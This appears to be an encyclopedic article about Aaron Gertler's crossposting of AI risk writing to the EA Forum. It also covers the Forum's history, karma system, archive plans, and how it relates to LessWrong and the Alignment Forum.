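# Aaron Gertler's crossposting of AI risk writing to the EA Forum

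## Aaron Gertler, the EA Forum and what a crosspost is

Aaron Gertler is a writer and editor who ran the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) for about three years, until December 2021. As part of that work he crossposted writing from other sites, which means he copied or linked it on the Forum. A few of these texts, mostly from 2020, were about artificial intelligence (AI). One was an essay on why machine learning researchers tend to dismiss existential risk from AI (AI x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several others came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work.

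Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and to act on what they find. Its causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit central to the movement, organises conferences, sends newsletters and runs the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. Anyone can open an account and post there.

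LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and CEA has described its readership as adjacent to CEA's own. The Alignment Forum is a site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It restricts who can post. It also shares a database with LessWrong, so its posts are already on both sites before anyone copies them to the EA Forum.

Open Philanthropy funds a wide range of causes. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, listed criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, health-related science and AI safety among its priorities. The organization also publishes the research behind its choices, and Gertler shared this research. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its older articles now carry an editor's note about the change.

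### The 2018 relaunch

Gertler ran the second EA Forum. Ryan Carey had set up the first, and CEA took it over in 2017 at his request. Trike Apps was going to stop hosting and maintaining the old software at the end of 2018. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (2018) described four options: buy an off-the-shelf discussion platform, patch the old code, adapt the code of the new LessWrong, or write new software from scratch.

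They chose LessWrong's code. Its developers had spent a year building a discussion site for a similar community, and the site had been public for most of that time. The old LessWrong had also used nearly the same set-up as the old EA Forum, so the team knew how to move years of posts without breaking the links to them. CEA kept its version as a fork, a separate copy that keeps taking in changes from the original, and planned to alter as little as it could. The LessWrong team wrote in *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* (2018) that it also expected to learn from CEA's changes.

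Gertler (2018), in *Welcome to the New Forum!*, announced the launch on 8 November, about two months later than CEA had hoped. One early user asked for a change of design because the site looked almost the same as LessWrong once the logo had scrolled out of view. The two sites went on sharing code for years, but that is now ending. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, reported that LessWrong had converted its own version of the code in 2025 and that CEA was writing a new codebase for the EA Forum. CEA had switched over the home page and the post page by June 2026 and expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months.

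The EA Forum changed how it ordered posts in 2018, and this mattered for writing from other sites. The old forum listed posts by date, newest first, so every link to an outside article pushed somebody's original work down the page, and CEA had been wary of allowing many links. The new front page, the default list where most readers first see new writing, ranks posts by votes and engagement as well as by age. CEA reasoned that a link nobody voted for would drop quickly and do little to displace other authors' posts. In the same announcement, the staff said that they would crosspost "high quality content from elsewhere". They wanted one hub where a search would turn up most of the movement's thinking on a topic, much of which was then scattered across personal blogs.

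Gertler had not yet joined CEA when it published this plan. The organisation's policy of bringing in outside writing therefore predates his crossposting, which makes it harder to read any single crosspost as a sign of his own views.

The relaunch also changed karma, the score that readers' votes give to a post, comment or user, by weighting votes according to the voter's own karma. On CEA's announced scale, a normal vote was worth one point from a newcomer, two from a user with 1,000 karma and three from a user with 25,000. A "strong vote", cast by holding the button down, was worth between one and sixteen points. A user with 5,000 karma had a strong vote worth eight, and nobody on the EA Forum had passed that level at the time. Three such users could give a post 24 points, as many as 24 newcomers casting normal votes. A post's karma is therefore a poor measure of how many people liked it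 and an even worse measure of how many read it.

CEA conceded that the system was more "elitist" than the old one, but argued that people who had contributed a lot were better placed to signal good work, and that the users with the most karma held very different views. It went ahead despite a separate objection from a commenter on the announcement, who wrote that LessWrong had adopted the same system and that nobody involved really understood how such scores affect people's motivation. If the scores were quietly damaging discussion on one site, the commenter argued, copying them would spread the damage to the other.

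### Gertler's job

Gertler's current EA Forum profile lists his time at CEA as 2019 to 2021 and his communications work at Coefficient Giving as 2022 to 2025. He now writes web content for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. His LessWrong profile is out of date and still lists him as working for Open Philanthropy. The résumé he wrote while at CEA gives his start date there as October 2018, which fits the posting record better than 2019 because his first posts as Forum staff, two guides to the relaunched site, date from 7 and 8 November 2018. Before that he had posted occasionally as an ordinary user.

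Gertler (2021), in *Writing about my job*, recalled that he applied to Open Philanthropy, reached the last round and was turned down. Open Philanthropy then referred him to a CEA event for people interested in operations work, which led him to apply for the CEA job. Three years later, Open Philanthropy hired him. Gertler (2021), in *Announcing my retirement*, gave 10 December as his last day at the Forum and said he would join Open Philanthropy in January as its communications officer, to help its researchers publish more of their work.

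CEA's title for him was content specialist, and the Forum was only part of what he did. In July 2021 he gave very rough estimates of where his time went:

| Share of time | Work |
|---|---|
| about 25% | writing and editing for other people, including feedback on draft Forum posts |
| about 25% | his own output: the EA Newsletter, the Forum's email digest, prize write-ups, Forum posts, some social media |
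| about 20% | email and outside meetings, including technical support and asking people to write for the Forum |
| about 15% | planning and internal meetings |
| about 15% | website writing, including the EA Handbook |

This breakdown of Gertler's time doesn't list crossposting separately. It must fall mostly under his Forum posts, which, together with two regular mailings and the prize write-ups, took up a quarter of his time. His AI crossposts therefore took up very little of his working week.

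Much of what Gertler posted in these years was routine, such as monthly updates from organisations in the movement, open threads for newcomers and notes on new features. Many posts were about the EA Forum Prize. When it began, CEA paid $999, $500 and $200 each month for the three best posts, and four moderators and the three users with the most karma chose the winners. Gertler also compiled the third edition of the EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings, and in April 2021 he asked users which older material from other sites the Forum should copy for its archives. That autumn he ran a creative writing contest with $22,000 in prizes.

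Gertler's moderation work included giving a few hundred people feedback on their writing and deleting "a truly staggering number" of comments that advertised escort services, according to his farewell post. On his résumé, he claimed a 300% rise in daily pageviews between March 2019 and September 2021. A well-wisher wrote under the farewell post that the Forum was more than four times the size it had been when he arrived, which is about the same increase. Both figures cover the whole site, so they don't show how much of the growth, if any, came from crossposts.

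When Gertler posted Open Philanthropy's research, he was sharing the work of one of the funders of his employer, CEA. Open Philanthropy's published grants list has four entries for general support and community building at CEA between 2019 and 2021: $2,756,250 and $1,755,921 in 2019, $4,146,795 in 2020 and $7,500,000 in 2021. These total about $16.2 million, excluding smaller grants for particular projects. The money was for CEA as a whole, however. *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* describes the largest grant as part of Open Philanthropy's efforts to enlarge the community of people who research humanity's long-run future. It does not mention the Forum or publicity for Open Philanthropy's reports.

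### Crossposts and linkposts

A crosspost is a full or partial copy of a text first published elsewhere. A linkpost is a forum post that links to a text on another site, often with an excerpt or a summary. The EA Forum welcomed both from the start. In *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, Gertler (2018) told users that they could contribute a lot by sharing interesting material "whether or not you wrote it yourself", because a post on the Forum makes an idea easier to find and gives people somewhere to discuss it. In *How to use the Forum*, a guide that CEA staff kept revising until 2022, Wise and Gertler (2018) asked anyone who posted a link to add an excerpt or a summary.

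Two of Gertler's posts from the summer of 2020 show how this affects readers. On 15 June David Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay about the growth of human society over many millennia, on Open Philanthropy's blog. Gertler posted it to the EA Forum the next day, in the short form. The Forum post starts with a link to the original and a note from Gertler explaining that he has copied only the beginning, "so people can see what it's about", and has not reformatted the rest. The essay's opening paragraphs follow. Readers who want the argument itself have to leave the Forum, and may not come back to comment.

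A month later he posted the full text of David Krueger's essay *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, which collects rules of thumb that might lead a busy researcher to dismiss the subject, such as the rule that alarm about new technology has a poor track record. In a note above the text, Gertler named Krueger, gave the Alignment Forum as the source, and said that the list seemed "worth building out further" and that there were good comments at the original link. EA Forum users added their own comments below the essay, but they would not see the answers Krueger had already received unless they followed the link.

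The labels are looser in practice than these two cases suggest, and they don't reliably show how much of a text was on the Forum. Gertler marked his post of *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) as a linkpost, but he pasted in Carlsmith's long summary of the report. He did something in between with a text from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He recommended reading the original because the footnotes were too laborious to transfer, but he kept the full text on the Forum to make it easier to search for.

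At the relaunch, moderators sorted posts into Frontpage, for ideas about doing good, and Community, for news and arguments about the movement itself. By May 2019 the Forum's staff had added "Personal Blog" to their definitions, according to *The Frontpage/Community distinction* (2019). Despite the name, a "Personal Blog" post is still on the EA Forum. Wise and Gertler wrote that the category was for posts on subjects outside effective altruism, or with no clear connection to doing good effectively. These posts don't appear on the front page unless a reader changes the settings, though they remain in the list of all posts and on the author's profile. An outside text in that category would therefore reach far fewer people. Moderators decided which posts belonged there, and as lead moderator Gertler had a say in the placement of what he posted himself.

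The EA Forum introduced tags on 1 June 2020, shortly before the two posts described above. A tag is a label for a post's subject. Readers can use tags to find everything on a topic, and can set their own front page to favour, demote or hide posts with a given tag. From that summer on, two readers could see different front pages at the same time, and someone with no interest in AI could hide posts about it.

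## The AI writing Gertler brought over, and his reasons

Gertler's EA Forum profile lists 253 posts, the first from November 2017 and the latest from June 2026. Eight of them, or about 3%, are about AI. Seven of those share other people's work, and the eighth is a question he asked the Forum's users. The eight don't include posts about existential risk in general, such as a review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a set of quotations from Ord.

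Besides the texts by Roodman, Krueger and Carlsmith, Gertler shared four others. The earliest came from AI Impacts, which had searched history for technologies that suddenly jumped ahead of their earlier trend, to help judge whether AI might do the same. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. Its *Historic trends in technological progress* counts the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, as a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. AI Impacts had published its findings in a series of articles, which Gertler collected in one post.

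*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, parodies arguments that machines could never become more intelligent than people. It offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be bigger than a human. Gertler (2020) shared the abstract and some excerpts on 2 April in a post of the same title, and called the paper "the best April Fool's Day joke in the history of effective altruism".

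Two more followed in December. One was a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about how people might live alongside digital minds that have moral claims. The other was Luke Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's grants in AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and used). Six months later, Gertler himself asked for an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research.

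| Date | Text | Original author | Source and form | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Feb 2020 | Historic trends in technological progress | AI Impacts | AI Impacts website; findings of several articles in one post | 55 |
| 2 Apr 2020 | On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines | Garfinkel and colleagues | preprint; abstract and excerpts | 24 |
| 16 Jun 2020 | Modeling the Human Trajectory | Roodman | Open Philanthropy blog; link and opening paragraphs | 50 |
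| 16 Jul 2020 | A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails | Krueger | Alignment Forum; full text | 25 |
| 15 Sep 2020 | New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain | Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy; link and long summary | 46 |
| 1 Dec 2020 | Sharing the World with Digital Minds | Shulman and Bostrom | academic paper | 12 |
| 17 Dec 2020 | Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking (so far) | Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy blog | 63 |
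| 14 Jun 2021 | What is an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research? | Gertler | his own question | 35 |

All seven crossposts date from 2020, when Gertler worked at CEA. He published 87 posts that year, so only about one in twelve was on AI. The seven had a median score of 46, against 29 for everything he posted in 2020. That gap means little, because prize announcements, monthly updates and open threads lower the 2020 median, and a few strong votes can move a post by 20 points. Comparing posts from a single source is more useful. Eleven posts from his CEA years pass on Open Philanthropy's writing or news, and the three in the table scored higher than the other eight, which covered topics such as recruitment, donation advice and annual plans.

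Gertler shared only a small part of what Open Philanthropy wrote about AI. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes at least six works from 2019 to 2021, and only one of the six, Carlsmith's brain report, is on Gertler's profile. The others include Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might be able to do the hardest and most important human work, and two 2021 reports by Tom Davidson, one on AI and economic growth and one on AI timelines. Their absence doesn't mean he thought less of them, since authors could post their own work.

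Gertler's profile shows no crossposts of AI research from his years at Open Philanthropy, although he had joined to help its researchers publish more and they wrote a good deal about AI. For example, Cotra argued in 2022 that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably ends in an AI takeover, and Carlsmith wrote a long report in 2023 on AIs that fake good behaviour during training. Gertler's posts under his own name in those years included the organisation's new website, a list of social science research it wanted to see and a technical report on mirror bacteria. The bacteria report has 249 karma, about four times as much as his highest-scoring AI post.

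### What his profile leaves out

Open Philanthropy also had its own account on the EA Forum. That account, now named Coefficient Giving, is listed as Gertler's co-author on the social science post of February 2024. Anything he or a colleague posted from that account alone would not be on his profile, so the profile can't show how much AI research he helped share as a communications officer.

At least one AI crosspost from his CEA years is also missing from the list of his 253 posts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a blog post published on 13 April, summed up the AI Impacts research two months after Gertler had collected the underlying articles. Katja Grace reported on 37 technological trends and ten events that clearly pushed one of them forward by more than a century's worth of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.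 She warned that some of the data was unreliable and that the method involved many judgments. The Forum copy opens with a note that Gertler crossposted it, but it presumably went up under another account. This brings his AI crossposts to at least eight.

Gertler may have posted more AI writing from an account he created for older material. On 6 January 2021 he posted the syllabus of a university course on doing good so he could tag it for later reference. He moved it to "Personal Blog" to keep it off the front page and told the other moderators he would do the same with similar posts. A user replied that a new syllabus wasn't clutter. Gertler (2021) answered in *EA Course Syllabus* on 14 January that he had recently set up an account called "EA Forum Archives" and would publish archival posts from there. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Effective Altruism Forum* still links to it as the account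 for archival material.

The last AI crosspost on Gertler's own profile went up four weeks before that reply, so the sudden stop after December 2020 could be due to a change of account rather than a loss of interest in AI. He still used his own profile later that January to post the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda and a critique of effective altruism by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and he kept sharing outside writing there for the rest of the year.

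### The archive and what he wanted in it

Gertler set out his reasons in early 2021, after the last AI crosspost in the table. *Should pretty much all content that's EA-relevant...* (Aird, 2021) asked Forum users whether nearly everything relevant to effective altruism, or made by people in the movement, should be copied or linked there. Gertler answered that CEA would eventually like almost all well-written material on effective altruism to be on the Forum in some form. He thought full text would be easier to search, but that a linkpost with a summary and good tags was also fine. He planned to spend that quarter filling in older material from the archive account.

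He said he kept the account separate because he didn't want to inflate his own karma and wanted to draw attention to archiving. Inflated karma matters somewhat on the site because a user's karma determines how much their votes count. The seven crossposts in the table earned a total of 275 karma under Gertler's name, although other people wrote the texts.

In *What material should we cross-post for the Forum's archives?* (April 2021), Gertler described the project as "cross-posting older EA-related content to the Forum". He said that people can find a Forum copy more easily through search and tags, comment on it, and add it to a sequence, an ordered set of posts meant to be read together. These benefits apply to writing of any age and on any subject, including AI.

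Work had already begun on transcripts of the 80,000 Hours podcast and on the newsletter archive of Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Next would come:

- many posts from the blogs of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, including GiveWell's series on geomagnetic storms
- most papers from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford
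- some posts from the blog Slate Star Codex and some LessWrong sequences
- criticism of effective altruism and its organisations by Ben Hoffman, Sarah Constantin and Zvi Mowshowitz

The plan to include critics counts against reading the archive as publicity for the movement or for the funder that supported CEA, though the team may not have followed it when posting.

Gertler's plan has no heading for AI. Writing on AI would have come in with the rest, through Open Philanthropy's blog, LessWrong or the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had covered alignment in episodes such as *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The users who replied put more emphasis on AI than Gertler had. The most popular reply, which has slightly more karma than the post itself, asked for everything on two blogs by Christiano and Shulman. Aird suggested nearly all the papers of the Future of Humanity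 Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, including its work on AI governance. The plan didn't mention the Alignment Forum, though someone in Aird's earlier thread had wanted more of its posts copied over. That user offered to start with their own research, but feared that automatic links would "pollute" the EA Forum.

Gertler and Aird disagreed a little about how to choose. Aird proposed linking work by people in the movement if it was much more relevant than average and good or otherwise interesting, and if the link was unlikely to annoy the author. Gertler cared mainly about relevance and quality. He slightly preferred authors from within the movement because they were more likely to answer comments, but he also saw an advantage in linking work by outside academics, since they were less likely to post it themselves and Forum users were less likely to have seen it. He was enthusiastic when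 Aird asked about an article on nuclear risk by such an academic. A text with no clear connection to effective altruism could still be posted under "Personal Blog".

Aird wanted an authorship rule because outside academics have published a huge number of articles on nuclear risk alone, and if one keen user linked them all, the links could make up a large share of the year's posts. "Especially good" is a vaguer limit than "written by one of us", and Aird expected that people unsure of where to stop would post less than they should. Gertler still thought quality and relevance were better filters, but he never turned them into a rule that two people would be sure to apply in the same way, so whoever did the posting had to use their own judgment.

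He was more exact about presentation, writing that one crosspost with a few sentences each of summary, commentary and takeaways was better than three or four with no context, because busy readers need a quick way to decide whether to go on. His AI posts of 2020 mostly fall short of this later standard. His notes on the AI Impacts articles, the spoof, Roodman's essay and Krueger's list are a few sentences at most. In them he says what he had copied and sometimes why he liked it, but he doesn't summarise the argument or say what someone worried about AI should take from it. Under Grace's post, a reader who liked the research suggested "an explicit note on why the question is interesting in this context". The suggestion was reasonable, because although Grace's first sentence mentions abrupt progress in AI, the examples that follow are pyramids, ships and bridges.

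### Clutter, the front page and permission

Aird gave his nuclear example partly because he worried about clutter. Gertler replied that if people shared so much interesting material that the site became hard to use, his team would have to fix the problem, and the people sharing would not be at fault. The team could ask for higher standards or let users filter out crossposts, but he thought the Forum was far from needing either. He was guessing about future volume in early 2021, shortly before his own archive added to it.

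The front page was a harder problem because people disagreed about whether old texts belonged there. Gertler had moved the syllabus off it in January to protect space for new writing, but the user who objected had been glad to see it. Gertler chose to leave archival posts in the list of recent discussion, where regular readers would learn to recognise the account and skim past it. In April Aird argued that old texts should start on the front page like any other post, because people have little reason to write comments on a hidden post that few will read. Aird had recently crossposted a Global Priorities Institute paper, which began on the front page, and both the paper and his comments on it drew responses. He had notes on a second paper from the institute, but someone had already crossposted it, and he wasn't sure that commenting there was worth the trouble.

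Aird's objection bears on one of Gertler's reasons for the archive, which was discussion. Discussion needs an audience, while search and tags work whether or not a post has been on the front page. Gertler replied four months later, in August, and accepted much of the argument. The podcast episodes were by then going on the front page, and he thought classic writing was probably better than the median new post. But he copied old texts in batches of around ten a day, and showing them all at once would have felt "spammy/overwhelming", so he suggested rotating them through the front page on a schedule. The Forum team now does something similar on a small scale. It puts some older posts back on the front page for people who missed them, and collects them under a "classic reposts" tag.

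Authors may also object to having their work copied. The Forum's guide *Link-posting is an act of community service* says that anyone can link to a text without asking, but that users should get permission before copying someone else's whole article, unless the author has already said they don't mind. It adds that users asking for permission can also ask whether the author would like to post the text themselves.

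Gertler copied Krueger's essay in full, and his note above it doesn't mention permission. He may have asked privately, and the Forum may not have had this rule in 2020. Copying can cause problems for authors even when they are clearly credited. Two people who answered Gertler's April 2021 question asked for essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. A user later copied some of them, then cut the copies to a summary and a table of contents after learning that Tomasik dislikes crossposts because they make it harder to keep his essays up to date.

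### Crossposting after Gertler

After Gertler left, the team kept crossposting AI writing, with clearer labels. It crossposted an essay on AI and economic growth from *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog that Cotra ran with the journalist Kelsey Piper. The note at the top says that the author gave permission but might not see or answer comments. The post has 28 karma and no comments.

In 2025 the Forum's staff crossposted some writing without a set plan, and one of their picks made a list of the ten most valuable posts. In 2026 a user suggested that they crosspost far more, to build a database of relevant writing that might also be useful to AI models. A staff member was wary, saying that the team should copy posts only with the author's consent and that attempts to automate the work had not gone well, though the technology might have improved. The staff member advised anyone who wanted to add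 many posts at once to keep them off the front page and group them in a sequence, which is close to what Gertler was doing in 2021.

Forum staff now also urge organisations and small conferences to post their own work, and some of the Forum's best posts have come from this. It takes time, and in 2026 the Forum had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Staff have asked readers who find something that belongs on the Forum to encourage its author to post it.

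## How the three forums share and separate AI safety writing

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database that the EA Forum does not use, so Gertler's copy of Krueger's essay was a new post with its own votes and comments.

### Moving a post between LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum, which opened on 29 October 2018, ten days before the new EA Forum. In the launch notice, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer Habryka (2018) said one of its core goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team rewrote in 2021, only about 50 to 100 members can post and comment there without review.

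Every post or comment that a member publishes on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but most of LessWrong's content is not on the Alignment Forum.

People who aren't Alignment Forum members can publish on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote the post, making it visible on both sites. Since August 2021 they can also submit to the Alignment Forum directly. The submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and moderators decide within three days whether to accept it for the Alignment Forum. If they reject it, they must give the author at least one sentence of explanation. If they accept it, the author can reply to comments on the post on the Alignment Forum but does not become a member.

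Comments follow similar rules. A member can promote anyone's LessWrong comment to the Alignment Forum, and when a member's reply appears there, the comment it answers does too.

| Who writes a comment, and where | Shown on LessWrong | Shown on the Alignment Forum | Shown on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, on the Alignment Forum | at once | at once | no |
| Non-member, on the Alignment Forum | at once | if accepted | no |
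| Non-member, on LessWrong | at once | if promoted | no |
| Anyone, under an EA Forum copy | no | no | at once |

The Alignment Forum shows only karma from its own members, so a post can have a high score on LessWrong and a low one on the Alignment Forum.

Promotion to the Alignment Forum has been less orderly than the rules suggest. A LessWrong user complained that the moderators had promoted a post comparing decision theories but not several others that seemed more relevant to alignment. The user couldn't tell whether every moderator had read and rejected the others or nobody had looked at them. One moderator answered that the second was more likely, and another admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly". At that time, only eight people could promote posts, and ordinary members could only suggest them. A post's absence from the Alignment Forum is therefore only weak evidence that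 alignment researchers thought little of it.

### The dispute over membership

In spring 2021 a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, published a complaint on LessWrong titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied three times since 2020 without a reply, and could reach the moderators only through a co-author, Owen Shen, who was already a member and knew one of them. When the two published a long review of interpretability papers on the Alignment Forum, the student couldn't answer comments on it, so Shen had to.

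The student did not object to a high bar, but wanted the team to publish it, answer applicants and avoid the impression of an "old boys' club". The student also thought academics who had never heard of the rationality community might find it odd that they had to post on its website, LessWrong, to join a discussion of AI safety. Scott Alexander, a blogger whose essays LessWrong features, had just become a figure in the American culture war, and the student feared that AI safety could be politicised by association.

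The LessWrong team apologised for the silence and promised to fix the bug that had shut out co-authors, but it defended keeping the forum closed. Nearly all the researchers it consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because open forums are usually full of poor comments. The team also saw members as more like curators than authors, because they can promote other people's writing. It therefore invited people it already trusted and treated applications as background information for the next round of invitations. On the forum's connection to LessWrong, the team said that earlier alignment forums had failed for lack of regular visitors, and that many of the researchers it wanted were already checking LessWrong often.

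The team and the student disagreed largely about what to compare the Alignment Forum with. The team pointed out that journals are harder to get into and usually have no comment section, while anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer. The student replied that anyone may submit a paper to a conference and discuss it there if it is accepted, and that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum. The team's case was stronger on submissions, since LessWrong was open to everyone, than on membership. It had published no examples of a sufficient record, and it didn't tell the student that theirs fell short until they asked in public. It also conceded that it might be overlooking interpretability work, which researchers often publish in ordinary computer science venues that the moderators followed less closely.

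During the argument the team rejected a review queue with feedback, which it thought would take two or three full-time staff. A few months later it introduced the three-day review. Each submission was published on LessWrong during the review, which addressed one of the team's objections to a queue, that authors get no response while they wait. The standard for membership stayed vague. According to the FAQ, people who work on alignment professionally may not qualify, and an offer is likely only after several members are "excited to see your work".

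### Copies on the EA Forum

A manual crosspost to the EA Forum is a separate copy that doesn't update when the original changes. Around 2020, one EA Forum user suggested that posts on both the EA Forum and LessWrong share a single comment thread, and guessed that this would be fairly easy to build because the two sites shared code.

CEA took a different approach when it announced a built-in crossposting function in about August 2022. (This date is an estimate. The announcement dates LessWrong's separate votes for agreement to two months earlier, and *"Two-factor" voting* (david_reinstein, 2022) described those votes as new on 25 June.) An author logged in to both sites can tick an option while drafting a post on either one, and the software publishes it on the other. Edits to the original carry over to the copy. The comments stay separate, but each page points readers to the other. Gertler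 had left CEA eight months earlier, so his AI crossposts had none of these features.

At first anyone could use the crossposting function. A LessWrong moderator recalled in the EA Forum thread *Forum + LW relationship* that several early crossposts got low scores and seemed to make LessWrong worse. The team then required authors to have 100 karma on the site they were posting to, as a sign that they knew its culture and weren't just looking for a bigger audience. Another participant understood the rule as 100 karma on both sites. The interface evidently didn't make the rule clear, because one user had never managed to crosspost and learned the likely reason from this thread.

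People in the same discussion disagreed about how close the two forums should be. One found LessWrong writers overconfident, fond of jargon and too ready to dismiss outside experts, and thought effective altruism would benefit from less of their influence. Another wanted more, arguing that the movement does best when it applies LessWrong's standards of reasoning to altruistic goals. A writer who posts on both sites favoured a clear separation because the audiences differ, but liked that crossposts showed there was a second set of comments to read.

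The crossposting function may not work now. On 3 August 2026, a user commented on Etherington's post about the new codebase that the crossposting option gave an error when they tried to log in to LessWrong. With help from an AI model, the user traced the error to the new site, which was intercepting requests that only the old code could handle. If the team hasn't fixed this, authors must copy their posts by hand again.

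### Where to post

The EA Forum judges posts by their relevance to doing good. Around 2020, a user asked which posts belonged on which site. Someone who was probably on the Forum's staff, since they called its rules "our rules", replied that a general post about good thinking could qualify for Frontpage or Community if a few opening sentences linked it to an issue in the movement. A second reply was stricter. Its author posted mostly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and used the EA Forum only for posts they would have put there even if LessWrong didn't exist.

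The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome if a researcher would raise it at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. During the open beta, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of writing, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research on alignment averaged 4.4 and machine learning research 4.2. Forecasting of advanced AI with no special bearing on alignment averaged 2.2, or about one post every three or four months.

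This helps explain why the EA Forum suited much of what Gertler shared. Roodman's growth model, Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and the AI Impacts research on sudden technological jumps are all closer to forecasting than to alignment research. Krueger's essay is the exception, and the main reason to crosspost it was to reach people who didn't read the Alignment Forum.

A commenter on LessWrong has since proposed something like Gertler's crossposting in the other direction. They wanted all relevant AI safety work to be linked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so that researchers wouldn't have to follow every blog and preprint feed, and suggested that LessWrong hire someone part-time to post the links. Another user doubted that including a good newsletter would be easy, because summarising papers well is a rare skill.

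### Who reads which forum

A crosspost can reach fewer new readers the more the forums' audiences overlap. The best available figures on this overlap come from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. In January 2023, *david_reinstein's Quick takes* used Similarweb to list other sites that EA Forum visitors used. LessWrong came first, with 13% "daily cross-visitation", ahead of 80,000 Hours with 9%. The Alignment Forum was one of many sites at roughly 1.5% to 5%.

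The 13% appears to mean that about seven in eight people who visited the EA Forum on a given day did not visit LessWrong that day. Many could have visited it later in the week, so the share who never read LessWrong must be smaller. The list came from what its author called a "quick go" at the tool, and it includes no sample size or margin of error. The Alignment Forum figure also leaves out anyone who read its posts on LessWrong.

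More recent estimates cover the sites' size but not their overlap. Similarweb (2026) ranked LessWrong 33,916th in the world for April 2026 and the Alignment Forum 310,121st, but gave no rank for the EA Forum. The average visit lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds on LessWrong, 1 minute 18 seconds on the Alignment Forum and 5 minutes 9 seconds on the EA Forum. Similarweb also gave the EA Forum a "similarity" score of 93% to LessWrong, but that score combines search terms, target audience and market overlap, and does not mean that 93% of readers use both.

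AI has taken up more of both forums since Gertler's crossposts. A post written before the first EA Forum opened predicted that few of its users would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would go to LessWrong. By 2023 AI safety was the most common topic label on new EA Forum posts, according to *EA EDA*, an analysis of the site's data. It ranked third for comments and for total karma, behind two labels for discussion of the movement itself. Most posts have several labels, so these rankings don't show AI safety's share of all posts.

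There are few figures on AI's share of the Forum in 2025. In *Is EA half AI*, a newcomer's question to the Forum, Andreu counted at least 6 AI threads among the 11 in a screenshot of the front page, but one screenshot can't show what was typical. Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and from 2025 up to the time of collection. AI timelines come up throughout their monthly summaries, but they didn't publish the share of posts about AI. Their keyword counts are some evidence that AI hadn't crowded out everything else. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more popular term than "existential risk" because some users were debating the suffering of tiny soil animals.

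In 2021, no major subject label covered more than 30% of posts on LessWrong. Starting in April 2022, the number of AI posts jumped while other subjects held steady, and a user who charted this found that AI posts often filled nearly the whole front page. An AI text crossposted from LessWrong to the EA Forum in 2020 came from a site where AI was one large subject among several, but AI is now the site's main subject.

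### The forums since 2023

In a 2023 discussion of how strict LessWrong should be with newcomers, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that the Alignment Forum might get a new name, give way to a broader forum or close. One user found it strange to expect people to read the site's founding essays on reasoning before they could post about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. The team member replied that nearly everyone in the field had read those essays when the forum began, but that the field had since grown. The team member somewhat wished that alignment researchers had another forum, which would leave LessWrong freer to shape its own culture.

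None of the three had happened by September 2026. The Alignment Forum still had its old name and its 2021 rules. Its FAQ entry *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four introductory series, although readers had called the list outdated and a team member had agreed to change it.

The forum's survival depends on Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that also runs LessWrong. In December 2025 Lightcone asked for about $2 million to get through 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), shows $1,457,155, just over that minimum. A year earlier, Lightcone had reported in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that many of LessWrong's activity measures peaked in 2023, but in 2025 the site had almost twice as many users as in 2024. New submissions more than tripled, and many broke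 the site's rules on AI-generated text.

Lightcone's appeal also cited a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people doing work it considered promising on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy used their answers about what had influenced them to estimate that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, against $223 for CEA and the EA Forum together. The second figure covers far more than the EA Forum, and Lightcone was quoting the survey to raise money. Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were the main public place online for detailed discussion of AI safety research. Rose also cautioned that such surveys are bad at detecting harm, because they go to people these projects have already helped.

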